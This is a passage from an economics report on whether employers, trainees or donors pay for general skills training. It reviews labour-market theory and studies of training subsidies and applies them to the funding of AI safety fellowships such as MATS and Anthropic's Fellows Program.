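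### Objections to the theory

Booth and Zoega (2004), in *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?*, object that most economists define wage compression by the ratio of pay to output, whereas Acemoglu and Pischke's condition concerns the difference between them. If an employer pays everyone 80% of what they produce, the untrained worker in the example earns 40 and the trained one 56. The ratio is the same for both workers, but the gap between output and pay grows from 10 to 14, so the employer has a reason to train. Booth and Zoega conclude that compression in the usual sense raises an employer's incentive to pay for general training but is not necessary for it.

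This doesn't change the condition on *D*(*t*), but it makes the condition easier to meet. Very unequal pay, like that among AI researchers, therefore isn't evidence that employers gain nothing from training. A lab could pay its best people many times what it pays beginners and still profit more from each of them than from each beginner.

Lentz and Roys raise a more serious objection in *Training and Search On the Job* (2023). In their model, workers look for better jobs while employed, and firms differ in productivity. They calibrated the model to the American economy using the wage histories of 12,655 people and average pay at 1,997 listed companies. They then compared a market where employed workers meet about 1.8 potential employers a year with one where they meet half as many.

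For a given firm and a given promise of future pay to the worker, fewer outside offers led to more training in the model, as Acemoglu and Pischke would expect. But across the whole economy, the share of workers with general skills rose as offers became more frequent, even though training fell at the least productive firms. When offers are rare, more people stay in unproductive firms and have weaker bargaining positions, and both reduce training in the model.

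Acemoglu and Pischke had already shown that wage compression can reduce total training while raising the employer's share of the cost when firms compete for recruits with packages of pay and training. But Lentz and Roys' result weakens the idea that poaching is generally bad for training. How far it carries over to AI research is uncertain. The workers in their model have no savings, so low pay early on hurts them badly, which is unlikely to be true of a well-paid engineer. If workers don't mind when they get paid, the frequency of outside offers doesn't affect how much a given firm trains.

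Lentz and Roys also show that the poaching externality depends on how employers set pay. In Acemoglu's model, workers bargain with a new employer when their only alternative is unemployment. In Lentz and Roys' model, the new employer has to outbid the old one. If training adds 20 a year at both firms, the old employer would pay up to 20 more to keep the worker, so the new one has to pay the full 20. The trainee and the first employer collect all 60 between them, and training that costs 55 goes ahead. The externality returns if the skill is worth more at the new firm. If training adds 20 a year at the first employer and 30 at the second, the second can hire the worker by paying 20 more and keep the other 10.

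### Predictions for a few rich labs

Frontier labs are few and rich, and they bid hard for each other's researchers. The models differ on what this implies for lab-funded training.

| Model | Why a lab might keep part of the gain | Predicted spending by labs on general training |
|---|---|---|
| Becker | It can't | None; staff pay through lower starting salaries |
| Job search | Rivals rarely approach its staff | Very little, since rivals approach them often |
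| Equipment and firm-specific knowledge | Its chips and software make skilled people more productive there | Some, for its own staff, and most at the labs with the most computing power |
| Asymmetric information | Rivals can't judge unpublished work | More at secretive labs, and little for people whose work is public |
| Poaching externality | Pay is below output at the next lab too | Some, but less than the labs would gain from as a group |
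| Skill weights | Rivals want a different mix of skills | Some for unusual combinations, little for skills every lab uses |
| Lentz and Roys | Rivals are less productive | Most at the most productive labs, even if bidding is fierce |

The bidding counts against the job-search explanation. Labs know who works for their competitors, and the $100 million packages that Silicon Continent mentions suggest that they bid very high for the most senior people. Skill weights also probably differ little among the largest labs, since they build similar systems and study similar risks. The weights may differ more between a lab and a small non-profit with an unusual research agenda, but the non-profit seldom has the money to act on the difference.

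Computing power looks like a more plausible source of wage compression. Good judgement about which experiments to run is worth more when a researcher can run large ones, and a rival short of chips can't easily match that. Secrecy may matter too, because outsiders find it hard to assess someone who has spent two years on unpublished work, though former colleagues who have moved can tell their new employer who was good. How much either lowers pay is unknown, because labs don't publish what their researchers are worth to them.

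These advantages mainly give a lab a reason to train its own staff. It has much less reason to pay for an outside programme such as MATS, whose fellows publish their work and can go to any employer. The labs are absent from MATS's list of cash donors, as most of these models would predict. But if MATS closed, a lab might hire some of the same people and train them itself, and it could expect to keep more of the gain.

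Labs could also overcome the poaching externality by funding training together. Acemoglu's employers can't make a deal with the next employer because they don't know who it will be, but a frontier lab could easily list the likely ones. In the example, the labs gain 24 as a group, while the lab that does the training gains only 16, so a common fund would make sense for them. Each would prefer the others to pay, but a handful of companies can probably settle that more easily than hundreds could. They have less reason to try while donors pay for the training.

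The theoretical case for donations is stronger at non-profits and universities. Lentz and Roys' externality arises when people move to an employer where their skills produce more, as often happens when someone leaves a small non-profit for a frontier lab. The non-profit can't collect what the lab gains, and the trainee can collect only part of it, so they would turn down some training that was worth its cost. If a grant pays for that training, the lab is one of the main beneficiaries.

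Very strong competition reduces how much training labs will pay for, but only almost perfect competition would reduce it to nothing. If a MATS fellowship raised a researcher's output at a lab by $200,000 a year and the lab kept a twentieth of that, it would earn $10,000 a year. It would then recover the $27,000 cost of the summer 2026 stipend and computing budget in less than three years, provided the researcher stayed. The cost would take longer to recover if it included housing, staff and mentoring, and the lab would lose money if the researcher left after a year.

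## Studies of employers that pay for general training

Employers often pay for training that rivals can use. Loewenstein and Spletzer (1998) found in *Dividing the Costs and Returns to General Training* that US employers nearly always pay the direct cost of training on their own premises. Employers also often pay for outside seminars, business school courses and vocational programmes. In the surveys that *General and Specific Training* (1999) analyses, employers and workers reported that most of what people learn in employer training is useful elsewhere.

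None of this by itself contradicts Becker, because an employer can pay the instructor and then recover the money through lower wages. Economists therefore have to look at what happens to wages.

### Whether trainees take a pay cut

Loewenstein and Spletzer used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began following about 10,000 young Americans in 1979 and later recorded who paid for their training. Workers seemed to bear little of the cost through lower pay while they trained. Training also raised pay more if a previous employer had paid for it than if the current one had. Wage compression would produce this pattern, because the employer who paid for the training keeps part of the gain until the worker changes jobs.

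Loewenstein and Spletzer attribute the result to wage guarantees. Workers who like their job may worry that the employer will take advantage of their reluctance to leave, so the employer guarantees them a certain future wage. If that wage is already more than the employer would otherwise have to pay, a small rise in output doesn't raise it, and the employer keeps the gain.

Veum (1995), in *Training, Wages, and the Human Capital Model*, ran a related test on 4,309 people from the same survey, aged 27 to 35 in 1992. About a quarter had received company-paid training at work, and 14% had received it elsewhere. Neither group had started on lower pay than workers with similar education, experience and scores on an armed forces aptitude test. A 10% increase in company-paid training away from the workplace was also associated with about 0.2% higher starting pay at the next employer.

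By contrast, *Wages and Mobility*, another American study, reports that workers who were still in training when interviewed had started on salaries 18% lower than other workers. Veum also found lower starting pay among such workers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These surveys are a poor guide to research fellowships, mainly because the training they covered was so short. Half of the people in Veum's sample who had company-paid training at work spent 50 hours or less on it over six years, about 0.4% of a full-time worker's hours. Even if workers had paid for all of that time through lower wages, a survey would be unlikely to detect the reduction. Employers also tend to train abler people, who would have earned more anyway, which can hide a pay cut. A MATS fellow trains for roughly 480 hours in twelve weeks, long enough for any lost salary to be obvious.

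### Hidden ability among German apprentices

German firms pay for much longer training, in apprenticeships that last about three years. Large firms in particular spend more on apprentices than they get back in work during the apprenticeship. Until the nineteenth century the apprentice paid the master a fee, as Becker's theory would suggest. Acemoglu and Pischke think this changed when large enterprises began to train and hire skilled workers. Journeymen who would once have set up their own shops now looked for jobs with employers who couldn't tell how good they were, which gave the firm that had trained them some power over their pay.

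Acemoglu and Pischke used West Germany's military draft to test their theory that firms train workers because they know more than rival firms about those workers' ability. Later employers could see that apprentices who left for military service had done so for a reason unrelated to the quality of their work. Other leavers included people the firm had chosen not to keep. If the theory is right, the drafted apprentices should later earn more than other leavers. They might even earn as much as the apprentices who stayed, despite being less able on average, because the training firm could no longer hold down their pay.

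The data came from two surveys, in 1979 and 1985/86, each covering about 30,000 German workers. Acemoglu and Pischke kept only men aged 23 to 59 who worked full time in the private sector, outside construction, and had gained no further academic qualification after their apprenticeship. About 80% had stayed with their training firm at first, and 3 to 5% had left for military service. In the combined surveys, those who left for military service earned about 3.8% more than other leavers (standard error 1.8 percentage points), and stayers earned about 3.2% more (standard error 1.2 points).

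Firm-specific skills don't easily explain this, because everyone who leaves a firm loses them, whatever the reason. Men who left for the army should therefore have earned no more than other leavers. In a separate survey of 526 men, those who had served earned slightly less than those who had not, which suggests that the difference did not arise because the army picked better workers or made them better.

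Still, the support for the theory is fairly weak. The gap between army leavers and stayers is much smaller than the margin of error, so the data show at most that the two groups earned about the same. In manufacturing, where firms spend the most on apprentices, the advantage disappeared for stayers in the 1979 survey and for army leavers in the later one, though both samples were small. Acemoglu and Pischke also looked for other signs of ability, such as using a computer at work or becoming a supervisor. Army leavers looked much like other leavers on these measures, although under the theory they should have been more able.

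Although AI safety fellows publish their research, a mentor knows things a paper doesn't show, such as who had the main idea and how much help the fellow needed. When the mentor works at a lab, that lab can judge the fellow before its rivals can. This gives labs a reason to let their researchers mentor, even if they would not pay anyone's stipend. For example, Anthropic employed Nina Panickssery's mentor and then hired Panickssery, though it might have done so on the strength of the published paper alone.

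### Free training at temporary-help agencies

An agency that supplies temporary office staff is perhaps the closest parallel to a charity that trains people for other employers. In *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, Autor (2001) used a 1994 government survey of 1,002 American agency establishments, with wage data on 333,888 of their workers. About 65% of the establishments offered free computer training, mainly in word processing and data entry. Workers trained in unpaid hours, usually before or between assignments, and didn't have to take a job with the agency afterwards. Annual turnover in the industry was above 350%.

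Becker's theory can't easily explain this. The skills were useful to almost any office, and the trainees were unpaid, so the agency couldn't recover the cost by lowering their wages during training. Autor argues that agencies offer the training because it helps them find able workers. Fast learners gain more from a free course, so they are more willing to accept slightly lower pay at an agency that offers one. The agency also tests trainees before and after the course and learns which of them are good. Its rivals don't have this information for a while, so the agency can pay good workers slightly less than their work is worth.

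The pay data fit this account. Workers at establishments that offered free computer training earned about 2% less than workers in similar occupations and the same area at establishments that didn't. When Autor compared branches of the same company, the gap was about 3.5%. He estimated that a gap of 1.4% would cover the cost of the training. In a separate survey, clients permanently hired about 10.5% of the workers at agencies without training each month, and the rate was about six percentage points higher at agencies with training.

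Agencies in markets with more rivals were more likely to offer free courses, and the pay gap between agencies with and without training was smaller there. In Autor's model, competition increases training because a little extra training is worth more to an able worker than it costs the agency, which makes it a cheaper way to attract good people than a raise. AI labs that compete for the same researchers might offer training for the same reason, but only if they could recover the cost.

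The comparison with AI safety is weakest on cost. Agencies spent an average of $118 on each trainee in 1995, and the summer 2026 stipend and computing budget at MATS were together more than 200 times that. The survey also didn't record which workers had trained, so Autor's pay gap is an average over all workers at an establishment, whether or not they had trained.

How agencies charge may be more relevant. Clients typically paid an agency 35 to 65% more than the worker's wage for someone the agency had tested and, in many cases, trained, so employers were willing to pay a third party for screening and general training. MATS provides labs with a similar service, largely at donors' expense. A recruitment fee of 10% on a $300,000 salary, paid by the lab, would more than cover one fellow's stipend and computing budget, but it would raise nothing when fellows went to poorer employers.

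### Training contracts and tuition benefits

An employer that trains its own staff can also ask them to repay the cost if they leave early. *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (Hoffman and Burks, 2017) studies a large American trucking company that taught thousands of people a year to drive heavy trucks. The course took two to three weeks and led to a commercial licence that any trucking firm would accept. Private schools often charged several thousand dollars for such a course. At first the company trained drivers for free and asked for nothing in return.

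Around 2002 the company introduced a contract under which new drivers owed $3,500 to $4,000 if they left within 12 months. It later replaced this with an 18-month contract whose penalty started at about $5,000 and fell by about $65 a week. Some states took longer than others to approve the first contract, and the company phased in the second one gradually, so its training schools adopted the contracts at different times. Hoffman and Burks could therefore compare new drivers at schools that had a contract to those at schools that didn't yet have one.

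Both contracts reduced quitting by about 15%. Under the 12-month contract, quitting fell most in the second half of the year and rose again once the contract expired. Drivers hired under the contracts were no more productive than those hired earlier, so the penalty seems to have worked by making people stay longer rather than by attracting better recruits. The company made more profit from training. Drivers were worse off than they would have been with free training and no contract, though not necessarily worse off than with no training at all.

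If drivers and the company could bargain easily, the penalty would not change who left. A driver would leave whenever the move was worth more to the driver than it cost the company, and the contract would only determine who paid whom. Hoffman and Burks suggest that this doesn't happen because the company can't negotiate separately with thousands of drivers and doesn't know what other options each of them has.

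The drivers also show why an employer might have to pay for training up front. Hoffman and Burks had credit records for a smaller group of them, whose median credit score was 564, compared with 723 nationally. Many of these people probably couldn't have borrowed enough to pay for the course themselves. The company collected only about 30% of the penalties owed, so it bore much of the cost of training those who left.

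A lab could write a similar contract for beginners it trains itself, but it would probably have less effect on them. Few of the drivers left for a direct competitor. Of those who answered a survey after leaving, only 12% had gone to another long-haul trucking job, and almost half had left trucking or were unemployed. A researcher who leaves a lab may well have an offer from another lab, which could pay the penalty. The contract would then repay the lab that did the training, but it would not keep the researcher. A charity could in principle ask fellows to repay their stipends if they took highly paid jobs, although this might put off the people who most need the money.

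Employers that pay for part-time degrees take a similar risk. Hoffman and Burks cite an estimate that as many as 85% of medium and large American firms offer to reimburse tuition. The economist Colleen Manchester, who first published as Colleen Flaherty, studied how this affects whether employees leave. *The Effect of Tuition Reimbursement on Turnover* (2007) uses the records of a non-profit institution, and *General Human Capital and Employee Mobility* (2012) concludes that tuition reimbursement increases retention. Becker's theory gives no reason to expect this, since a degree is about as general as training can be.

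Manchester also surveyed part-time MBA students, 87% of whom had help with tuition from their employer. Of those, 42% had to stay with the employer for at least a year after they finished. Compared with students who had no obligation to stay, those with a long obligation were less likely to say they planned to leave, and those with a shorter one were more likely. The survey recorded only stated plans, and students might have chosen employers, or employers might have set terms, with those plans in mind.

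People who already intend to stay have more reason to start a degree at their employer's expense, so comparing those who use the benefit with those who don't can easily exaggerate its effect. A part-time degree can also take years, and anyone who leaves partway through loses the funding for the rest. A twelve-week full-time fellowship gives people no similar reason to stay. Manchester's findings are more relevant to a lab that sends its own engineers on safety research courses than to one deciding whether to fund outsiders.

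### How often rivals poach apprentices

Poaching is hard to measure because a worker who moves after training may be someone the employer was happy to lose. In *Poaching and Firm Sponsored Training*, Mohrenweiser, Backes-Gellner and Zwick (2011) therefore counted a German firm as a victim of poaching only if its best apprentice in an occupation left on qualifying and earned more elsewhere than the firm paid the apprentices it kept. Using employment records from 1999 to 2003 linked to a survey of employers, they found that about 2.9% of training firms met this definition.

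The true figure is probably higher, because the study left out firms with only one apprentice in an occupation and firms that kept none of their apprentices, both of which may lose people to rivals more often. But poaching seems to have done little lasting damage. According to the 2013 version of the study, the firms that lost apprentices to poaching were often shrinking at the time and couldn't match outside offers, and they reduced their intake of apprentices only slightly afterwards. In the published article, Mohrenweiser, Zwick and Backes-Gellner (2019) conclude that poaching is a temporary event and not a general threat to apprenticeships.

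This conclusion applies to firms that were still training. A firm that had given up on apprentices for fear of losing them would not appear in the sample, and Mohrenweiser and colleagues accept that the threat of poaching may influence training more than poaching itself does. The German construction industry may be an example. Acemoglu and Pischke describe it as the only industry in the country where firms didn't pay for training voluntarily. Firms that trained nobody had to pay a levy, which went to firms that did. Acemoglu and Pischke suspect that turnover in construction was too high for firms to profit from training without the levy. A common training fund for AI labs could use a similar levy.

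The 2.9% rate is almost certainly too low for AI research. Mohrenweiser and colleagues studied people at the start of their careers and set aside the poaching of experts, whom firms may hire for knowledge developed elsewhere. Collective agreements also set pay for most German apprentices, and nobody offers them packages close to those that labs have offered senior researchers. The finding about shrinking firms is more likely to carry over, because those firms were vulnerable when they couldn't afford a counter-offer, and small AI safety non-profits are nearly always in that position.

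### Which employers train, and how they split the cost

Large firms provide more training than small ones almost everywhere. Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2025), in *Who Pays for Training?*, found this pattern in data from more than 100 countries, and it held when they compared firms in the same country, industry and year. Detailed records from China and Mexico pointed to two reasons: more productive firms were more likely to train workers, and firms that paid out a larger share of their revenue to workers were less likely to do so.

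Ma and colleagues used these patterns to infer who pays, since nobody can observe the split directly. They compared models in which the employer pays all the direct costs, the worker pays them all, the two choose what is best for them jointly, or each pays a fixed share. If workers paid and decided, they should want more training where they receive more of the revenue, but the records show the opposite. The models reproduce these patterns only when employers pay enough of the cost to decide how much training to provide.

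When Ma and colleagues fitted the models to the American economy, the one in which employers and workers split the cost of training in fixed shares matched the data best. If employers paid the whole cost, training would have to be implausibly profitable to explain how much they provide, and if workers paid it, the returns to training would have to be implausibly low. This evidence is indirect and concerns only the costs that arise after hiring. Employers in the models can still pass on some of the expected cost by offering lower starting wages, so the results don't rule out the kind of payment Becker described.

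The link between employer size and training seems to hold in AI safety, where the labs with their own fellowships are among the largest employers. The effect of having only a few employers is harder to predict. In Ma and colleagues' model, average training first rises and then falls as more workers move into the most productive firms.

The model also implies that small firms fall furthest short of the ideal amount of training, because their workers receive a larger share of what the firms earn and better employers are more likely to hire their staff away. Ma and colleagues therefore favour larger subsidies for small firms, although they calculate that even a uniform subsidy would raise net output in the United States by 7%. That reasoning about small firms supports the theoretical case for giving to small non-profits that want to train their own researchers. It is harder to apply to a fellowship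 like MATS, which serves both small and large employers, and whose fellows may not know which they will join until the training is over.

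## How much subsidised training would have happened anyway

Ma and colleagues used a model to estimate the effect of a training subsidy. Several governments have subsidised training, and economists have compared the people and firms that received the money with others that didn't. In some of these programmes, most of the money paid for training that would have happened without it.

### Deadweight, displacement and additionality

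Deadweight, which includes training that the trainees would have paid for themselves, is one reason a grant may add less than it seems to. Another is displacement: the trained person may take a post that an equally good candidate would have filled. Additionality is what a grant adds once an evaluator has subtracted deadweight and displacement. If a donor pays for *N* places, a share *d* of them is deadweight, and a share *s* of the remaining trainees displace someone, the number of researchers the grant adds is

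*N*(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)

Evaluators estimate deadweight, the share of subsidised training that would have happened anyway, by comparing a group of people offered a subsidy with similar people who weren't. They use groups because one trainee's record can't show whether that person would have trained without the subsidy. Suppose 20 out of 100 people offered a subsidy use it, but only five more people train in that group than in a comparison group of 100. Then 15 of the 20 would have trained anyway, so deadweight is 75%.

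Displacement is harder to measure because the person who lost out on a post is rarely in the data. An evaluator would need to know how many trained people the whole labour market would employ with and without the subsidy. Most studies of training subsidies don't estimate this, so figures for displacement tend to be guesses.

### Courses that people and firms had already planned

In January 2006 the Swiss Federal Statistical Office posted training vouchers to 2,437 people aged 20 to 60, chosen at random from participants in a labour survey. *Money Matters* (Messer and Wolter, 2009) compared them with about 14,000 people from the same survey who got no voucher. Neither group knew about the experiment. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about a dollar), and recipients could spend them on any course that started by July.

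Recipients redeemed 449 vouchers, or 18.4% of the total. About 40% of recipients took a fee-paying course that year, compared with 34% of the control group. The vouchers therefore raised participation by only about six percentage points, roughly a third of the share of recipients who used them. Messer and Wolter put the deadweight at about 60%, while the rounded figures here give about two-thirds.

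Deadweight varied widely with education. Among university graduates, 21.1% redeemed their vouchers, but 91.4% of those vouchers paid for courses they would have taken anyway. Among people with only compulsory schooling, 9.5% redeemed theirs, and almost two-thirds of those vouchers paid for training they would not otherwise have taken. Every 100 vouchers sent therefore added about six participants among the least educated and fewer than two among graduates.

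Voucher size also mattered. People redeemed 12.6% of the 200-franc vouchers, but these produced no significant rise in participation, so Messer and Wolter count all that spending as deadweight. Offering free advice by telephone made no difference.

The 60% figure is less certain than a randomised experiment might suggest. Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues followed the same people for another year in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market* (2011) and found that participation rose by 12 percentage points, which would imply much less deadweight. Their sample included only people still answering the survey in 2007, and those who took courses were slightly more likely to keep answering. They found no significant average effect on earnings or employment a year later, though large effects would have been surprising because the courses averaged only 42 hours.

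England tried subsidising employers through the Employer Training Pilots, which began in six areas in September 2002 and later covered about a third of the workforce. They offered free or subsidised courses, worth about £1,000 per person, to employees without the basic qualifications expected of a 16-year-old school leaver. Employers had to give these employees 35 or 70 hours of paid time off to study, and most could claim compensation for the wages.

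In *Incentivising employers to train low-skilled workers* (2006), Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues used employer surveys to compare how training changed in eight pilot areas and in two similar areas without the scheme. About 8% of eligible employers would have provided this kind of training without a subsidy. In its first year, the scheme raised that share by about 0.4 percentage points in the first group of pilot areas and 0.7 points in the second. The researchers calculated from these results that 10 to 15% of the training under the scheme was additional. At that rate, each extra £1,000 course cost the government about £6,700 to £10,000, before wage compensation.

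Neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the second estimate allows for a rise of about three points, in which case deadweight would have been much lower. But *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011), a longer study, also found no significant effect on training in the first three years.

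Over the same period, the pilots did well on take-up, the usual measure of success. In the first six areas, the number of employers signing up doubled from about 2,400 in the first year to 4,800 in the second, and the number of new trainees rose from 17,000 to 43,000. High take-up is to be expected when a widely advertised scheme offers to pay for training that some employers already provide.

### Whether employers cut their own spending

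Employers in the Swiss experiment paid for about half of all fee-based courses, and Messer and Wolter found that the vouchers had no effect on the chance that an employer would pay. They added that employers would be more likely to cut back if vouchers became permanent, since a company has no reason to change its training budget because of a single surprise letter.

Schwerdt and colleagues found that voucher recipients were 14.8 percentage points more likely to take a course without employer funding, and 2.8 points less likely to take only employer-funded courses. In 2011 they interpreted the second figure as people adding a course of their own to one their employer paid for. The published version, *The impact of an adult education voucher program* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2012), reports instead that the vouchers appeared to crowd out employer-funded training. According to What Works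 Growth's summary of the published version, *How to evaluate case study*, almost 20% of people who used a voucher did so in place of a course their employer would have paid for. Since 2.8 is about 19% of 14.8, the two versions may be different interpretations of much the same numbers.

In Ireland, by contrast, grants seem to have increased some employers' own spending. What Works Growth describes a study of training grants to Irish exporters and high-technology firms between 1999 and 2002. Irish-owned firms that received grants spent more of their own money on training, while foreign-owned firms spent neither more nor less. Frontier labs are probably more like the foreign-owned firms, if those were mostly large companies that could already afford the training they wanted.

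Holzer, Block and colleagues (1993), in *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?*, used three years of data on manufacturers that had applied for training grants from Michigan. Because all the firms had applied, comparing them removes some of the difference between firms that want to train and firms that don't. Firms that received a grant had a large increase in training hours and a longer-lasting fall in scrap rates, the share of output too faulty to sell. If the grants had only replaced the firms' own money, training hours would not have risen. But the increase happened only once, so the grants don't seem to have led firms to train more year after year.

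The largest American study, *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025), covers similar grants in 18 states. Dillon and colleagues matched firms that received a grant with others in the same industry that had similar employment and job advertising over the previous five years. Five years after the first grant, employment at the firms with grants was about 12.4% higher than at the matched firms. They conclude that the grants did not purely replace private money.

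They also found that grants were more common where many employers competed for the same workers. This fits the idea that firms there hold back from training for fear of poaching, but another possible explanation is that they struggle to hire people who are already trained. The pattern was the same in states that gave money to almost any firm that applied and in states that chose among applicants, so it seems to come mainly from firms' decisions to apply.

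These results are evidence that not all of the training would have happened anyway, but they don't show how much would have. Firms apply for grants when they have plans for their staff, and they may have planned to expand in ways that their past hiring doesn't reveal. The median grant was only $1,000 per trainee, which seems too little to explain all of a 12% difference in employment.

Many of the states also required firms to contribute, typically half the cost of the training. Donors could similarly ask labs to share the cost of a fellowship. If a lab refused to pay half, that would be some evidence that it wouldn't have paid the full cost, though it might refuse because it expected donors to cover the full cost anyway.

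### Training that moves from one person to another

A subsidy can also take training away from people who don't qualify for it. From 1998, Dutch firms could deduct an extra 40% of the cost of training employees aged 40 or over from their taxable profits. Profits were taxed at 35%, so this saved them 14% of the cost. *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (Leuven and Oosterbeek, 2000) used a 1999 survey to compare workers just below and just above the age limit. In the past year, 54.7% of the 41-year-olds had trained, compared with 37.7% of the 39-year-olds. There was no such jump in 1994, before the tax break.

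Leuven and Oosterbeek's estimates suggest that the tax break raised training among older workers by much less than 17 percentage points, the gap between 41-year-olds and 39-year-olds. They estimated how much each group would have trained without the tax break by looking at workers aged 25 to 30, whom it was unlikely to affect. They assumed that training at other ages would have risen by as much as it did in this younger group between 1994 and 1999. On that assumption, about 61% of 39-year-olds and about 58% of 41-year-olds would have trained in 1999. The 41-year-olds were close to their expected level, and almost all of the gap came from a fall in training among the 39-year-olds.

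Firms may have sent older workers on courses in place of younger ones, or delayed training until their staff turned 40. In the published version, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2004) concluded that the gap was mainly due to postponement and that the tax break had not stimulated training. The exact numbers are doubtful because the comparison of 39- and 41-year-olds involved only 204 people and the result depends on the assumption about younger workers.

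Abramovsky and colleagues suspected that some English employers had also delayed training until the subsidy reached their area. Using areas about to join the scheme as the comparison group, they estimated that the scheme raised the share of employers providing training by 0.6 percentage points. Using areas that never joined, they estimated that it lowered the share by about 0.4 points. The difference between the estimates is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction one would expect if employers had waited.

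Fellowships could cause similar delays. A graduate might turn down a junior research job, hoping to get into the next cohort, and would then look like someone who couldn't find work without the fellowship.

Displacement can mislead an evaluator in much the same way. Imagine 100 fellows and 100 equally able applicants who narrowly missed a place. Without the programme, employers would have hired 50 from each group. With it, they hire 60 fellows and 40 of the others. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the fellowship raised a person's chance of a job by 20 percentage points, but employers hire 100 people in total with or without the programme.

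### When the money raises pay

Subsidies can also raise the price of whatever is in short supply. Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much public research spending has this effect. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists can't grow quickly, so part of any funding increase goes to higher pay for existing scientists. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring this could make research funding look 30 to 50% more effective than it is.

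Training grants should suffer less from this problem than research grants, since they are meant to increase the number of researchers. But they still have it if something other than money, such as a shortage of mentors, limits the number of places. A donor who raises the stipend without adding places pays fellows more but trains no more people. The higher stipend may still do some good by attracting better applicants or people who couldn't otherwise afford to come.

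### How fellowships differ from these programmes

Most of these studies concern government subsidies to employers or ordinary workers, so their estimates of deadweight can't be applied directly to AI safety fellowships.

Some differences suggest that fellowships have less deadweight than the Swiss vouchers. Many Swiss adults can pay for a 42-hour evening course out of their wages, and a third were already taking courses. A twelve-week research placement costs far more and involves about 480 hours of work. Fewer people would pay for one themselves, and few are for sale. The Swiss vouchers that changed behaviour were also the larger ones, and a fellowship is worth many times more than any of them.

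On the other hand, the Swiss and English schemes were open to almost anyone in the target group, while MATS made offers to only 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026. The figure for Swiss graduates suggests that deadweight is higher in such a selective group. Labs are also much richer than a typical English employer.

The subsidies also differ in form. *Using Tax Deductions to Promote Lifelong Learning* (2017), a later Dutch study, examined a tax deduction for people who paid for their own courses. The deduction had no effect on single people with low incomes, but it raised by 10% the chance that single people with high incomes would claim it, roughly the reverse of the Swiss pattern. One possible reason is that a voucher covers the course at the time, whereas a tax deduction helps only people who can pay first and wait for the refund. Fellowship stipends are closer to vouchers in this respect.

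The alternative to a fellowship also differs from the one in the English pilots, which show whether employers would have trained their own staff without a subsidy. Without a fellowship, a person might join a lab's own programme, take an ordinary junior job, start a doctorate or study privately for several months. Until someone compares fellows with similar people who didn't get a place, any figure for deadweight in AI safety is a guess.

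### A hundred donated places

The cost of adding a researcher depends heavily on that guess. In an invented example, a donor pays for 100 fellowship places at $50,000 each, a total of $5 million. Labs or the fellows would have funded 40 of the places anyway, which leaves 60. Half of those 60 fellows fill posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have taken. The grant therefore adds 30 researchers at about $167,000 each, more than three times the price of a place.

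Replacing the invented 40% with figures from the studies makes a large difference. In the table below, half of the people who would not have trained without the subsidy still displace someone.

| Share of places that is deadweight | Source of the figure | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Invented | 30 | $167,000 |
| 60% | Swiss vouchers, all recipients | 20 | $250,000 |
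| 85–90% | English pilots | 5 to 7.5 | $667,000 to $1 million |
| 91.4% | Swiss vouchers, university graduates | 4.3 | $1.16 million |

The assumption about displacement matters just as much. If a lab has a fixed number of safety posts, nearly every fellow it hires displaces another candidate, and the grant might add almost no researchers there. If the lab hires everyone who is good enough, displacement is close to zero, and the cost in the first row falls to about $83,000. A displaced candidate may also find another job in AI safety. If that post would otherwise have stayed empty, the field still gains a researcher.

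Deadweight spending can still help the field, depending on what other funders do with the money they save. In the first row, the donor spends $2 million on the 40 places that others would have funded. A lab that saves this money might spend it on other safety research, but if it spends the money on making its models more capable, the donor has in effect paid for that work instead.

The calculation so far excludes any benefit from training those 40 people. Suppose that without the grant they would have trained, and started work in the field, six months later. Suppose too that everyone who enters the field leaves after five years, and that the 40 would have left on the same date either way. The 30 added researchers then contribute 150 years of work, and the 40 contribute an extra 20. The total of 170 years is equivalent to 34 added researchers, so the cost of each falls from $167,000 to about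 $147,000. If half of the 40 took posts that someone else would have filled during those six months, the extra work falls to 10 years and the cost rises to about $156,000.

Acceleration matters more if people leave the field sooner. If they stay only two years, the 30 added researchers contribute 60 years of work and the 40 still contribute an extra 20, which lowers the cost to $125,000.

Starting early also matters more when deadweight is high. At 90% deadweight, the grant adds only five researchers, who each work for five years, or 25 years in total. The 90 people who would have entered the field anyway add another 45 years by starting six months early, if none of them displaces anyone. Including those years lowers the cost from $1 million per added researcher to about $357,000 per five years of added work, and nearly two-thirds of that work comes from people who would have entered anyway.

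## The training that frontier labs already fund

Some labs already train outsiders at their own expense, and the terms they offer give some idea of how much training they would pay for if donors paid for less.

### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. The pilot was mainly for mid-career engineers and scientists thinking of moving into AI safety. Fellows worked full time for six months and received $2,100 a week plus benefits. The research budget was about $10,000 per fellow per month. Fellows were not employees, and they used only open-source models and public interfaces to commercial ones. They met Anthropic researchers every week, and the company aimed for each fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

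The stipend was still $2,100 when Anthropic recruited for its October 2025 cohort. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing power. The pilot covered only safety topics, such as supervising models that outperform their supervisors. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the engineering school USC Viterbi, lists five tracks for January 2027: safety, security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy. Anthropic advertised the economics and policy track at $4,615 a week.

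Anthropic has published different figures for the share of fellows it hires. In its announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it reported that over 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full time. In the job listing for the same cohorts, it reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received an offer, which some may have turned down. By late 2026, it reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined.

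The apparent fall means little. If the first cohort was as small as planned, 40% of it was four to six people, and one person more or fewer would have changed the share by 7 to 10 percentage points. The later figure is more reliable because it covers many more people.

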